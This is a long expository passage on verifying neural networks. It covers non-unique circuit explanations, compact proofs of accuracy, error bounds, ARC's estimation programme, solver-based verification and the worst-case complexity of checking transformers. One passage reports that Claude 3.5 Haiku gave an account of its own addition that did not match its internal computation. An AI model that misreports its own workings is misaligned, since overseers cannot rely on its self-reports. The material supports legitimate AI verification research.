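One objection is that a successful explanation may not be the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on a network small enough to examine exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

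They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for each inside the network. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match their steps to groups of neurons. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

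Other researchers have reached conflicting explanations unintentionally. They trained small networks on group composition tasks, such as working out the combined effect of two rearrangements of five objects. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) gives four lines of evidence that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and, in effect, multiply matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* concludes that they sort the rearrangements into families called cosets. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the two mechanisms are inconsistent, although both seemed to be valid explanations of the same model. There are only 14,400 pairs of rearrangements of five objects, so the researchers could confirm that the network was right on every input, but this did not show how it worked.

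Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. For verification, this reply is mostly right, because one accurate explanation that covers every input is enough. All 85 circuits give the correct answer on all four inputs to XOR, so choosing the wrong one wouldn't make a claim of correctness false.

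If nobody has checked every input, two explanations can agree on every tested input and disagree elsewhere. For example, the two-column rule and the full addition algorithm give the same answer to 98.65% of random five-digit sums. A researcher who compared them with a model only on sums with short carries couldn't tell which one the model used. If the researcher chose the wrong one, they would also be wrong about whether the model adds correctly.

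The account of the addition model is also uncertain in places. The outputs of one head could form either two groups or three, and Quirke and colleagues say their description would work for either with small changes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it a virtue for an explanation to be hard to vary, meaning that small changes would make it fit the evidence worse. The addition account lacks this virtue in its description of that head. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also favour grading explanations by the proofs they make possible, and *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) takes this approach to the disputed group models.

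### Typical inputs and rare ones

A more serious objection for verification is that an explanation may hold on most inputs but fail on the rare ones that matter. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found two published circuits that did not match their full models, and both did much worse on their worst inputs than on average. For example, the circuit for completing sentences with a name did badly in romantic contexts. Some failures followed a pattern like this, which researchers might be able to fix, but others looked random.

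The same circuit can also succeed where its explanation predicts failure. According to the explanation, GPT-2 Small finds the name that appears twice and outputs the other one. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested sentences in which both names appear twice, so this method shouldn't work. The full model still preferred the right name about 89% of the time, and the circuit almost always did. The researchers who found the circuit had evidently located useful components, but their account of what those components do was incomplete.

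An average can also hide this kind of failure when the task is addition. Suppose the 0.94 came from uniformly random sums. Only 1.35% of such sums have a carry that passes through two or more nines, so the mapped nodes could fail on all of them and still reach 0.94.

Some methods for finding circuits are likely to leave out the parts needed for rare inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which includes addition among its six tasks, finds a separate circuit for each input and keeps the components that appear in at least a chosen share of those circuits. This is a sensible way to find what a task usually needs, but any threshold above about 1% will probably exclude a component that matters only for long carry cascades in random five-digit sums.

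Researchers can answer this objection well for addition, because its rare cases are known and easy to generate. They can run the test that keeps only the mapped parts on each class of cascade, and require it to pass in every one. They can also search for inputs on which the mapped parts and the whole model give different answers. For a task without a complete list of classes, they would have to rely mainly on this search.

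### A million sums or a short proof

Quirke and colleagues checked their algorithm by writing it as a Python program and running it on a million additions without an error. This is an odd choice, because the algorithm can be proved correct in a paragraph. Testing the program on a million sums has the same limits as testing the model on a million questions, and it provides no evidence about longer numbers.

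Even without a proof, someone could check the five-digit algorithm completely by trying the 243 sequences of column classes and the 200 cases for a single column. These shortcuts are safe because the algorithm's structure is known, unlike the model's. A compiled program could also run the algorithm on all 10 billion sums in a few minutes.

The test checks the program that the researchers actually wrote, while a proof on paper could miss a programming mistake. But writing a proof also requires the researchers to state each step exactly, and the published descriptions needed that precision. The text of the April 2024 version states that an uncertain column can't send a carry when it receives one, which would break every cascade. The table beside that sentence gives the correct result, and the sentence apparently names the wrong class.

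The 2025 formula for TriAdd works only if the model settles the columns from right to left, a condition that a proof would have made explicit. Suppose three neighbouring columns are uncertain, uncertain and carry. Combining the first two before looking at the third gives "no carry", which is wrong. The order on the map is right to left, so the formula works there, but a model that combined columns in a different order would need a different formula.

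The algorithm is the best-supported part of the account, and none of this casts doubt on it. The doubtful part is the claim that the weights implement the algorithm, and neither the million sums nor the short proof is evidence for or against that claim.

### How production models add

Researchers know much less about arithmetic in the models people use. In the best-known account, Anthropic researchers traced in 2025 how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. For 36+59, they found two parallel calculations that together gave 95. One estimated the size of the answer, combining a number near 36 with one near 60 to get something near 92. The other found the last digit exactly, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

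This works because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. If the estimate is off by less than 5, the nearest number with the right last digit is the correct answer. The model therefore doesn't need an explicit carry, but a larger error would make the answer wrong by ten. For long numbers, an estimate that close would be very hard to make directly, so the model would need some other method.

The researchers confirmed part of this account by testing the model on a journal citation. To predict the citation's year, the model had to add the volume number to the year before the journal began, and the memorised fact about 6 and 9 helped it do this too. When the researchers replaced that fact with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in the digit they expected.

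When asked how it had got 95, the model's answer described a different method, which was to add the units, carry the one and add the tens. It had probably learned that explanation from human text, while training shaped the calculation separately. Asking a model how it works therefore cannot replace examining it.

Anthropic's method also has limits for verifying a model. *Circuit Tracing* describes tracing the calculation one prompt at a time, in a replacement model that approximates parts of the original with components that are easier to interpret. An explanation of how the model adds 36 and 59 may not hold for the other 9,999 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and the replacement may not match the original exactly. Running the original on all 10,000 sums would be much easier than explaining each one.

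Later work has looked for carries in open-weight models. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-4B's internal values at each layer to predict the sum of a column, the carry into it and the final digit as the model added three ten-digit numbers. All three became readable at about the same depth, which suggests that the model works out the column sum and the carry together. One probe predicts a continuous quantity that gives the carry when rounded down.

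If models store the carry as a continuous quantity, small errors near the boundary would produce wrong carries. This would fit the carry errors that Bie and colleagues found at borderline columns in commercial models. Many of the other errors came from lining up the wrong digits of the two numbers. Carry and alignment errors together made up 88% of errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 63% for GPT-5 and 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The small addition models never have to learn to line up numbers of different lengths, because each digit always appears in the same position. A map of a commercial model would also have to include that step.

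A probe shows that a value is present, but the model may not use it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier work for detecting carries in language models without showing that they affect the answer. It also asks whether the addition circuits found so far are unique and faithful, or only incidental to how the models add.

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) cites several studies that found that pretrained models use rules of thumb for particular ranges of numbers and make errors that don't fit the school method. It also reports that a small model trained to multiply four-digit numbers built an explicit representation of the carry when given a suitable format. The two results are compatible because the training data of a general-purpose model never forces it to learn a systematic carry. Finding a clean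 algorithm in a small model is therefore little reason to expect the same one in a large model, even if both give the right answer.

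## Turning an understood mechanism into a proof

A description of a model's useful parts doesn't prove that the model is right, because the parts it leaves out also affect the output. A proof has to show a limit on how much error those parts can cause. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. They call such a proof compact if it takes much less computation than running the model on every input.

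### A program and an argument

Each proof has two parts. The first is a program, C, that takes a model's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument, Q, that for all weights, this number is no higher than the model's true accuracy. If C returns 0.95 for a model, that model is right on at least 95% of inputs.

Because Q covers all possible weights, a mistaken explanation of the model can make C return a low number, possibly zero, but it can't lead to a false bound. A proof is therefore a stricter test of an explanation than ablation or patching, which a wrong explanation can pass.

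A program that always returns 0 satisfies Q with no computation, but it is useless. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Someone who understands the mechanism can write a program between these extremes that skips cases the mechanism makes redundant. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs. Q concerns exact real numbers, so a complete proof must also cover the rounding errors that occur when a computer runs C.

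### How the model finds the largest number

In the main experiment, Max-of-4, each input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, with one token per number, so there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The model has one layer with one attention head, no MLP, and about 8,300 parameters. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such models with different random seeds, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

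The attention head gives each of the four numbers a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 3.4. For the input 12, 40, 25, 38, the 40 gets about 12 times the weight of the 38, or 92% of the total. The head then copies the numbers it attends to, raising each one's output score in proportion to its weight, so 40 scores highest. The margin is much smaller for the input 40, 39, 39, 39, because the 40 gets only 53% of the weight.

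Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one input in 7,000. The order of the numbers also slightly affects the scores, as does a path from the last number to the output that bypasses the attention head. The same description fits all 151 models.

### Three proofs for one model

| Proof | What the program goes through | Average bound | Operations |
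|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | All 16.8 million inputs | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | About 87,000 combinations of three numbers | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | About 2,000 pairs of numbers | 0.702 | 2²¹ |

The brute-force proof is exhaustive testing. It uses no knowledge of the mechanism and makes no worst-case assumptions. The usual rule of two operations per parameter per token gives only about 2⁴⁰ operations for a model this small, so the published count seems about 100 times too high. Even by the lower figure, the cubic proof takes about 30,000 times fewer operations than brute force.

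The cubic proof uses the way attention adds up contributions. For a given last number, the right answer beats a particular wrong answer if

w₁(c₁ + d) + w₂(c₂ + d) + w₃(c₃ + d) + w₄(c₄ + d) > 0

Here w is the attention weight of each number before the head scales the weights to add up to 1, c is how much copying that number favours the right answer over the wrong one, and d is the same quantity for the direct path. If we ignore the effect of order, each term depends only on its own number and the last number, so the total is lowest when the free places all hold the most harmful number.

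If the model answers 40 for both (12, 40, 12, 7) and (25, 40, 25, 7), it must also answer 40 for (12, 40, 25, 7). The program therefore needs to check only inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and copies of one other number, assuming the worst possible order for each. When a check fails, the program counts every input that depends on it as wrong. On average, about 770,000 of the inputs it counts as wrong for a model are ones the model answers correctly.

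The sub-cubic proof goes through only the largest and last numbers. Numbers well below the largest get little attention, so the proof groups them together and assumes the most harmful copying effect that any of them has. It also finds the most harmful direct-path effect over all possible last numbers and uses it in every case.

Worst cases chosen separately can contradict each other. Suppose one contribution to a score is −5 when the largest number is 20 and +5 when it is 30, and a second is the opposite to within 0.1. Their sum never falls below −0.1, but adding their separate minimums gives −10.1. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average of the second contribution into the first before taking the minimums, which raised the average sub-cubic bound from 0.349 to 0.702.

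They tried 102 strategies, 100 of them variants of the sub-cubic proof. In some, they replaced the model's matrices with simpler approximations and assumed the worst case for the remainder. The weakest published bound was 0.0000034, which covers about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. Strategies that used more knowledge of the mechanism gave shorter proofs but generally weaker bounds. Among proofs of the same kind, models that fitted the explanation more closely tended to have higher bounds.

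### Small errors, assumed at their worst

Ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained parts with neutral values, but a proof has to allow for the values that do the most harm. Gross and colleagues call substituting these worst-case values a pessimal ablation.

This would be a serious obstacle for the map of the five-digit addition model, since values from unrelated questions cut its accuracy to 0.62. The worst possible values can only lower it further, so a proof that used only that map could not guarantee accuracy above 0.62.

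The problem is worse when errors pass through several layers. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a general formula for it. If a layer can magnify an incoming error by at most K, and its own unexplained parts add an error of at most δ, then

error after the layer ≤ K × error before the layer + δ

Suppose K is 2 and δ is 0.01 at every layer, and the right answer leads its nearest rival by 1 in the explained version of the model. An error of ε in each final score can reduce that lead by 2ε, so the proof works only if ε is below 0.5. For comparison, the last column gives the typical error if the layers' errors are unrelated and later layers don't magnify them.

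| Layers | Worst-case error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.024 |
| 8 | 2.55 | 0.028 |
| 12 | 40.95 | 0.035 |

The proof fails at six layers, even though the typical error is still far too small to change any answer. The proof can't rely on the smaller figures unless someone proves that the errors are in fact that small.

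Even a single layer has this problem, because it multiplies several matrices together. In the Max-of-4 models, one pattern in the attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next, so a description that keeps only that pattern is very accurate. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each underlying matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too high, which made the accuracy bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up in practice.

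### Longer inputs and other tasks

The cubic proof scales well to longer inputs. Gross and colleagues applied it to another 604 models, most of which found the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. The proof took less than two minutes even for 20 numbers.

| Numbers per input | Possible inputs | Estimated accuracy | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 0.999 | 0.941 | 0.705 |
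| 10 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.999 | 0.914 | 0.674 |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.561 |

Exhaustive testing will never be possible for 20 numbers, so this is an improvement over brute force. But the model has only one layer, and longer inputs don't add steps through which errors can build up.

MLPs are harder to deal with. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a one-layer model that adds numbers on a clock with 59 hours, so that 50 + 20 gives 11. They found that its MLP approximates an integral. Each neuron contributes a rectangle, and the total area is greatest for the right answer. The approximation was off by only 3% to 5%, but the upper bounds they could prove on that error without trying every input were 48% to 70%. The bounds are loose because the proof assumes that the curve being integrated is as steep as possible everywhere and that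 the rectangles' errors never cancel. They also cover only part of the MLP's calculation, so they don't bound the model's accuracy.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* does give accuracy bounds for models with a hidden layer similar to an MLP. The task is again to combine two rearrangements of five objects, and the program proceeds as follows:

1. It builds an idealised model that follows the researchers' explanation exactly.
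2. It calculates the smallest lead that the right answer has in the idealised model. The explanation makes this lead the same for every input, so one run is enough.
3. For each input, it calculates a limit on how far the trained model's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the input as correct if the lead is larger than that limit.

The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It proved that 45 of the 100 trained models were at least 95% accurate, but its bound was close to zero for about half of the 100, even though all of them were almost perfectly accurate. Many of the models with poor bounds turned out not to follow the explanation. An earlier explanation based on cosets gave a bound of zero for every model. Interventions on the network had seemed to support that explanation, but they gave similar results on a model that it could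 not describe.

A proof about an idealised model isn't enough without the comparison in steps 3 and 4. For example, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that three idealised networks for clock addition almost surely become perfectly accurate as the number of neurons grows without limit. This result supports the algorithm, but it doesn't establish anything about a trained network unless someone also bounds the difference between the trained network and the idealised one.

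### Attempts on a language model

Researchers have had to design these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, which represents the values at many layers as combinations of features from one shared list. A program could in principle turn any crosscoder into a proof by adding up its errors layer by layer.

The researchers tried this on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They obtained meaningful bounds for individual MLP layers, but the errors were too large to give one for the whole model. Much of the error came from features that affect the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only about 30% of the total feature strength at a neuron. Changing how the crosscoder was trained raised this share to 80% but increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by 20%.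 As of mid-2026, whole-model accuracy bounds of this kind existed only for very small networks on exactly defined tasks.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove narrower statements in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. They take an observation about one input, such as which tokens receive the most attention, and prove that it still holds when that input is changed within a limited range. This can show that the observation isn't a fluke. But a proof for inputs near 55555+44445 doesn't cover the other 10 billion sums, and the model can attend to the same tokens and still give a wrong answer.

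### Estimates instead of proofs

If worst-case assumptions make proofs too weak, we can instead assume that unexplained errors behave typically. Gross and colleagues suggest this, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their work, has made it a research programme. ARC wants to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights, at least as accurately as random sampling could with the same computation.

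ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three events coincide, each with a probability of one in a million. If the model's structure shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, compared with about 10¹⁸ to observe the catastrophe directly.

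The estimate depends on the three events being independent. If they always happen together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. An ARC researcher acknowledges in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that such estimates can be terrible. ARC hopes that whenever one fails, some structure in the model explains the failure and can be added to the calculation. The researcher says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of this.

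The failure rate calculated earlier for the two-column addition rule was a small example of such an estimate. It was exact for the rule, because random digits are independent, but slightly too high for a trained model.

ARC's main result so far concerns untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from a known distribution of inputs and calculates approximately how its averages, spreads and correlations change at each layer, without running the network on any input. For random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method in some cases matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,700 runs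 of the network. A sample of 5,700 runs would almost always contain no such event.

The advantage shrinks with depth, and with eight hidden layers the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method assumes that internal values nearly follow a bell curve and tracks only the simplest departures from it, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make more complicated departures important. ARC has since launched a contest with a prize pool of at least $100,000 to improve the estimates for random networks. Its partner, AIcrowd, calls the eventual goal of handling trained networks "remarkably hard".

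Even if that succeeds, these estimates, like the other estimates of rare failures, can help testers decide where to look but can't replace a proof.

### A proved 0.95 and a sampled 0.999996

A proof that a Max-of-4 model's accuracy is at least 0.95 would allow about 839,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million possible inputs. A test of a million random inputs without an error would give a 95% confidence interval for accuracy whose lower end is 0.999996, which allows about 62 wrong answers.

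For someone who only wants to know how often the model fails, the test is much more informative than the proof. It would be just as informative for inputs of 20 numbers, because the limit a random sample puts on the failure rate doesn't depend on the size of the domain. The proof removes the risk of an unlucky sample, but more testing can make that risk negligible. About 3.7 million answers without an error would support the same limit with 99.9999% confidence.

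The proof's main advantage is that it can identify inputs on which the model is certainly right. The program arrives at 0.95 by counting the inputs whose answers it has proved correct, so a user can check whether a particular input is among them. If it is, no backdoor or unlucky combination of weights can make the answer wrong, provided the proof covers rounding and the user runs the same model. A sampled test gives no such assurance about inputs outside the sample.

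The proof does not cover the other 5% of inputs. If a user's inputs all fall in that group, the proof gives no limit on the failure rate, but the sampled limit still applies in a weaker form. If those inputs are equally likely, each is 20 times as likely as in the test, so the limit rises from 3.7 to 74 failures per million.

For one of the models that combine rearrangements, the program's bound was 100%, so it proved all 14,400 answers correct in less time than testing them would take. An equally complete proof for five-digit addition would have to show that the unexplained parts of the model never turn a right answer into a wrong one on any of the 10 billion sums.

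## Checking all inputs with a solver, and building models that permit it

A solver can sometimes settle a claim about billions of inputs without running the model on each of them. It takes a logical formula and either proves that the formula has no solution or returns one. To verify a network, a tester encodes the network's calculation and the negation of the claim as a formula. If the claim is that the network is always correct, the formula is true when x is an input in the task domain, the network turns x into y, and y is not the correct answer. If this formula has no solution, the network is right on the whole domain. Any solution is a counterexample, and the tester can run the network on it to confirm the failure.

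A compact proof requires someone to understand the mechanism first, whereas a solver can start from the weights alone. But so far solvers have handled only small networks, narrow claims about larger ones, and models rebuilt so that a solver could check them.

### Many inputs in a few cases

A tiny network shows how this works. Let t be the sum of the two digits in a column and the carry coming in, so t runs from 0 to 19. The network calculates the carry going out:

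carry out = ReLU(t − 9) − ReLU(t − 10)

ReLU, a common component of neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Its graph is therefore made of two straight lines, and a solver can handle each separately.

| Case | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| t is at most 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t is between 9 and 10 | t − 9 | 0 | Between 0 and 1 |
| t is at least 10 | t − 9 | t − 10 | 1 |

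No whole number lies strictly between 9 and 10, so the middle case never occurs and the network is always right. The three cases cover all 200 combinations of digits and incoming carry. If training had produced ReLU(t − 8) − ReLU(t − 9) instead, the solver would have returned a counterexample with t = 9, such as 4 + 5 with no incoming carry.

The number of cases can double with every ReLU. Fifty ReLUs allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵, so practical tools are designed to avoid checking them one by one and calculate limits on each value instead. The simplest limits are intervals, but they are too loose here. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 10 and the second between 0 and 9, so intervals only show that their difference is between −9 and 10. Better tools use limits that are linear functions of t. When t is at least 10, the ReLUs equal t − 9 and t − 10, so their difference is exactly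 1. If the limits are still too loose, the tool splits the domain into parts and recalculates the limits on each.

α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, combines these two steps. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the scoring. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong result costs 150, and running out of time earns nothing. Running out of time is a common third outcome in practice, and it leaves the claim undecided.

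### Why attention and normalisation are hard to encode

Feed-forward networks multiply varying values by fixed weights, so their formulas are linear within each ReLU case. Attention also multiplies varying values by each other, because each attention score is a sum of products of two numbers, q and k, that both depend on the input.

The graph of q × k is a saddle, so no plane fits it closely. Suppose q and k each lie between −1 and 1. The plane q − k + 1 is never below the product, so it is a valid upper limit. But at q = 1 and k = −1 it gives 3, while the product is −1. A second valid plane, k − q + 1, is exact at that corner but just as far off at the opposite one. Taking the lower of the two planes at each point would give a tighter limit, but that limit is not flat, and the number of flat pieces to track would grow exponentially through the network.

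*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses a weighted average of the two planes. Any such average is also a valid limit, so an optimiser can search for the weights that give the strongest result. On six-layer classifiers of film and business reviews, the method certified changes to a word's internal representation up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could. Most of the models also used a simplified normalisation that leaves out the variance.

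Softmax adds another difficulty because raising one token's attention weight lowers all the others. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three weights, the first between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. A verifier that treats the weights separately can't rule out a tie at 0.5 between the first two. But the weights must add up to 1, and their lower limits already add up to 1, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

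In *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi solve one step of this problem exactly. They assume that each token's score can vary independently within an interval. The most harmful combination then gives the most harmful tokens their highest scores and the rest their lowest. A verifier that sorts 49 tokens by the harm they do has to try only 50 combinations instead of 2⁴⁹.

They tested this on small attention models that tell handwritten zeros from ones, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.03. The share of correctly classified images with a proof of robustness to these changes rose from 46.5% to 92.5%. On a model with 16 tokens that recognises all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. The calculation still treats the scores as varying independently, which they don't in a real model, so it allows for combinations that can't occur.

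Layer normalisation, which most transformers apply repeatedly, divides each vector by its own standard deviation. This puts a square root and a division by a varying number into the formula. Researchers often change the model to avoid these operations. The competition's transformer benchmark consists of two image classifiers, one with two layers and one with three. Its designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, whose scaling is fixed once training ends. The two models classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

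### The size of language model that tools can reach

Parameter count is a poor measure of which networks verification tools can handle. The same competition includes a convolutional image classifier with 138 million parameters, slightly more than the smallest GPT-2. But the classifier has no attention, and some of the classifier's tasks allow only a single pixel to change.

GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, is the largest language model for which Zhang and colleagues report certified next-token predictions. They took 50 short inputs and let every number in the tokens' internal representations change by up to 0.002. For 20 of the inputs, they certified that no such change would alter which token in the whole vocabulary the model ranked first. On GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million parameters, they certified only which token an attention head attends to most. This succeeded in 41% of cases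 and took about 45 minutes per sample.

The GPT-2 Small result isn't a full proof, because part of the error limit comes from sampling, although Zhang and colleagues double the sampled estimate as a safety margin. The result also covers only changes of at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. Users can enter only whole tokens, so each certificate covers just one prompt that anyone could enter.

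This mismatch affects any task with discrete inputs. To cover all five-digit sums, the formula must let each digit take ten separate values. A tool that works with continuous regions would also check inputs halfway between a 3 and a 4. The carry network above gives 0.5 when t is 9.5, and such a tool would report this as a failure although no sum can produce that value of t.

### Proofs over real numbers

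Solvers usually work with exact real or rational numbers, while the deployed model rounds. A solver can therefore prove statements that fail in floating-point arithmetic, such as (x + y) − y = x for all x and y.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden et al., 2026) cites earlier work that used numerical error to refute published claims of robustness. It also describes more mundane ways a proof can fail to apply to the intended model. Developers usually convert a model to another format before giving it to a verifier, and the conversion can change how the model pads its input or which tokens it ignores. The verifier may then produce a valid proof about a slightly different model.

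Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the rules within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a claim, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must meet the specification exactly, and the output is recomputed with one fixed software version. If the output meets the conditions only within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the closest cases still depend on how the software rounds.

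TorchLean is meant to close these gaps by defining the model once in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every proof. The same definition can run on real numbers, on intervals, or on a bit-level model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. An outside solver can search for a proof, and Lean then checks the solver's bounds against that definition.

One stage of an experiment with a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary software and 1,212 seconds under the bit-by-bit model, about 80,000 times as long. On 30 tasks with a small image classifier, the methods that ran in Lean proved at most 6. An outside solver found evidence for 13, but Lean had not yet checked that evidence. The proofs don't cover GPU routines, so someone still has to test or assume that the routines match the definition.

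### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study whether a given transformer that accepts or rejects its inputs accepts any input at all. Verification often reduces to this basic question. If a transformer accepts exactly the inputs on which some model breaks a rule, then the model can break the rule exactly when the transformer accepts at least one input.

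For idealised transformer encoders with unlimited input length and precision, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer for every such transformer in finite time. This remains true if the precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) cites a later proof that two layers of softmax attention are enough for undecidability, even without information about token positions. Whether one layer is enough is still unknown.

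Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem then becomes decidable but can be NEXPTIME-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time. It has been proved that no method can solve all such problems in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

Limiting the input's length helps more. If the limit is n tokens and n counts towards the size of the problem, deciding whether any input makes the model fail is NP-complete. Checking a proposed failure takes one run of the model, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. If n is written as an ordinary number, the problem becomes NEXPTIME-complete, because a few digits can then allow an enormous input.

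*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that verification is even harder for fixed-precision transformers in which each attention head selects exactly one token. Deciding whether such a model accepts no input (emptiness) and deciding whether two such models accept the same inputs (equivalence) are both EXPSPACE-complete. In the worst case, the memory needed for either problem grows faster than any fixed power of the models' size.

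A small transformer can check a very long count. If the input lists the binary numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on, an attention head can find the previous number at each step, and the model can check that the new one is larger by one. If the model accepts only complete 40-bit counts, its shortest accepted input lists about a trillion numbers. Bergsträßer and colleagues extend this by arranging such lists in rows and comparing each row with the one before it. For a transformer whose size grows as a power of n, the shortest accepted input can then have at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, which is more than 10¹⁹ for n = 6.

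If "accept" means "give a wrong answer", such a model passes every test of reasonable length and still has a failure. But someone built this model to count, and the theorems concern the hardest models in a class. They rule out a method that works quickly on every transformer, but they do not rule out one that works quickly on a particular adder. Five-digit addition has inputs of a fixed length, so we can always determine whether a model does it correctly, if only by testing all 10 billion sums.

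The results also apply only to methods that always reach an answer. Tools that sometimes return "unknown" can be fast without ever giving a false proof. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that can't hold large counters, because these might be easier to verify. They leave to future work the equivalent question of how compactly softmax models can describe such inputs.

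### Four properties of a small circuit

Since ordinary transformers are so awkward to encode, Somani changed the model instead. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* defines four properties of a circuit on a declared list of inputs:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit makes the same choice as a reference program on every input.
- **Invariance:** changes that shouldn't matter, such as different text inside a quotation, leave the choice unchanged.
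- **Edge necessity:** removing any one connection changes the choice on at least one input.
- **Robustness:** the choice stays the same if every number in the last internal vector shifts by up to a fixed amount.

Somani first tested these on a model with about 8,000 parameters and two tasks, each with 128 possible inputs. The tasks were to close a quotation with the right mark and to close a bracket with the right type. The solver verified all four properties for both circuits, which had three and six connections.

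It is easy to run all 128 inputs, so the solver wasn't needed to show equivalence. It contributed the robustness result, which covers infinitely many small changes around each input. But that result was fragile. When Somani retrained the design, which used a piecewise-linear substitute for normalisation, the verifier couldn't decide robustness for half the inputs of either task. Removing normalisation altogether solved this.

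### Rebuilding a model the size of GPT-2

For the larger experiment, Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 Small with sparsemax in place of softmax. Sparsemax also produces weights that add up to 1, but it is made of linear pieces and gives many tokens a weight of exactly zero. Somani then removed all 25 normalisation steps through further training. Removing them raised the model's average prediction error on web text by only 0.0087. The total increase over a standard model trained the same way was 0.0716.

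Somani next looked for small circuits in the model that already performed the two tasks. One bracket circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to select it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones. Another, selected on 512 prompts, was right on 255 of 256 new ones. The next was right on all 512 new prompts, but it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it hardly simplified the model. A quotation circuit with 17 connections got one prompt in 512 wrong.

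Both tasks require the same steps, finding the opening mark and copying its type. The difference must therefore come from how training distributed the computation across the network, so an easy task evidently doesn't guarantee a small circuit.

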